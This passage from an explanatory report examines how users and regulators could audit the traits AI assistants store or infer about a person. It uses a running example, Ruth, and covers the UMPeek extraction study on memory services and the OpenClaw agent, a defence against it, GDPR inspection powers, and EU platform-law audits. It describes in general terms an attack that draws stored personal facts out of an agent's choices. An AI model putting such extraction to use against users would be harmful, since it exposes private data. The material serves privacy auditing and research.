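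UMPeek performed worse on commercial memory services. Li and colleagues gave invented chat histories to Google's Memory Bank, Amazon's AgentCore Memory and the Mem0 Platform, and allowed only three requests per user. The average score was 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best older method. On average, half of the claims that UMPeek recovered did not match the reference. If an auditor's list contained "low income" and Ruth's file did not, she would have reason to ask questions but no proof. The true error rate may be lower, because the researchers checked for only one known fact per user and counted everything else as wrong, including claims that might have matched other stored information.

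They also chose 20 facts per service that they had already confirmed the service had kept, so the scores don't show how often UMPeek would find a record when nobody knew whether one existed. The same applies to their test of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. OpenClaw had kept only 28 of the 206 facts they checked. They tested 25 of those 28, and the agent's first answer revealed the fact each time.

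Li and colleagues tested neither the ChatGPT app nor the Gemini app, and all the users in their tests of commercial services were invented. Even a perfect score on those apps would not solve the problem of reread chats, because the researchers define a user model as any information about the user that the system brings to a decision, whether a stored label, a saved memory or an old letter fetched a second earlier. UMPeek can suggest that the agent used information about Ruth's budget, but not where that information was. It also cannot recover a trait that never affects a visible choice, so it could not show that a file was complete.

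Defences against this kind of attack could make such audits harder. One defence compares each answer with the answer the agent would have given without personalisation, and withholds choices that reveal too much. It reduced UMPeek's average score to 0.187 but also made the agents less useful, because the choices that reveal a person's preferences are often the ones that help that person.

### Inspection by data protection authorities

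An authority with access to the provider's systems can look for a record directly instead of inferring it from its effects. Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities carry out audits, obtain access to personal data, premises and equipment, and order a controller to provide information. They can also order a controller to answer an access request properly, correct or erase data, or stop processing it. These powers apply to any provider whose processing falls under the GDPR, whatever the size of its service.

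An authority could compare the copy Ruth received with the provider's databases. If it found a "low income" label that the provider had not sent her, it would have direct proof that the disclosure was incomplete. It could also ask for the full text the model received with her hotel question, if the provider had kept it, and have the provider rerun the question without the debt letter. These steps would distinguish a stored trait from a reread chat much more clearly than an outside experiment could.

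Inspectors would still have to know where to look. A provider may spread information about a user across a memory service, an advertising system, safety logs and temporary files, and its own staff may not have a full list of these places. An inference that the model makes only while it is running would leave no record to find. The authority could ask the provider to test for such inferences with a probe or decoder, but the results would be uncertain and would cover only the traits the authority had thought to ask about.

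Authorities have so far concentrated on other questions. Italy's regulator, which began investigating ChatGPT in 2023, dealt mainly with training data, the information OpenAI gave people, and age checks. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), which Ireland's Data Protection Commission published on 4 December, also concerns training. The Commission had been talking to several global technology companies about agents that connect to services such as email and private messages. Some had planned to train their models on those messages, and the Commission obtained commitments that they would not. It also told the companies not to train on special-category data, such as health data, unless they fully complied with the GDPR.

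The statement shows that a regulator can learn things from inside a company, such as those training plans, that outsiders could not discover by testing an assistant. But the Commission did not report examining what traits assistants infer about their users, or whether access requests return those traits. It plans to keep assessing other data protection issues with agents and personalised tools, which could include both questions.

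### Audits and researcher access under EU platform law

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders more access, but only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines. These services must pay for an independent audit every year. Under Article 40, regulators can demand data and require a company to explain how its algorithms work. Researchers approved by a national regulator can also request data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights or to the protection of minors.

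A researcher might use Article 40 to find out how often an assistant labels adults as minors, or whether it shows more expensive loans to people in debt. She could not use it just to check Ruth's file, because the purpose must be research into systemic risks. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security problem.

Coverage depends on how a company offers its assistant. Facebook, Instagram, Google Search and Microsoft's Bing are designated services, so an assistant built into one of them may come within the rules. In 2024 the European Commission used the DSA to demand documents from Microsoft about Copilot in Bing, though its concerns were false information and the manipulation of voters. It is less clear whether a separate app is covered. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in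 the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million, but these duties apply only after the Commission designates a service. A designation limited to search might also leave out the memories that ChatGPT uses in ordinary chats.

Article 15 of the Digital Markets Act requires a *gatekeeper* to give the Commission an independently audited description of how it profiles consumers. A gatekeeper is a company that the Commission has designated because businesses depend on it to reach customers. The Commission passes the description to the EDPB, and the gatekeeper must publish an overview and update it at least once a year.

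The duty covers profiling on or across the services named in the gatekeeper's designation. The Act allows the Commission to name virtual assistants, but its first designations, in September 2023, included none. The designated companies included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Article 15 might still cover an assistant indirectly. If Meta began using Europeans' conversations with Meta AI to choose ads on Instagram, a designated service, Meta's description of its profiling should include that use.

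An audited description would explain Meta's methods without listing the labels attached to Ruth, but it could still help her by showing which kinds of label exist. If the public overview mentioned income bands and the copy of her data contained none, she could ask Meta about that category and, if the answer did not satisfy her, tell the regulator which category to investigate.
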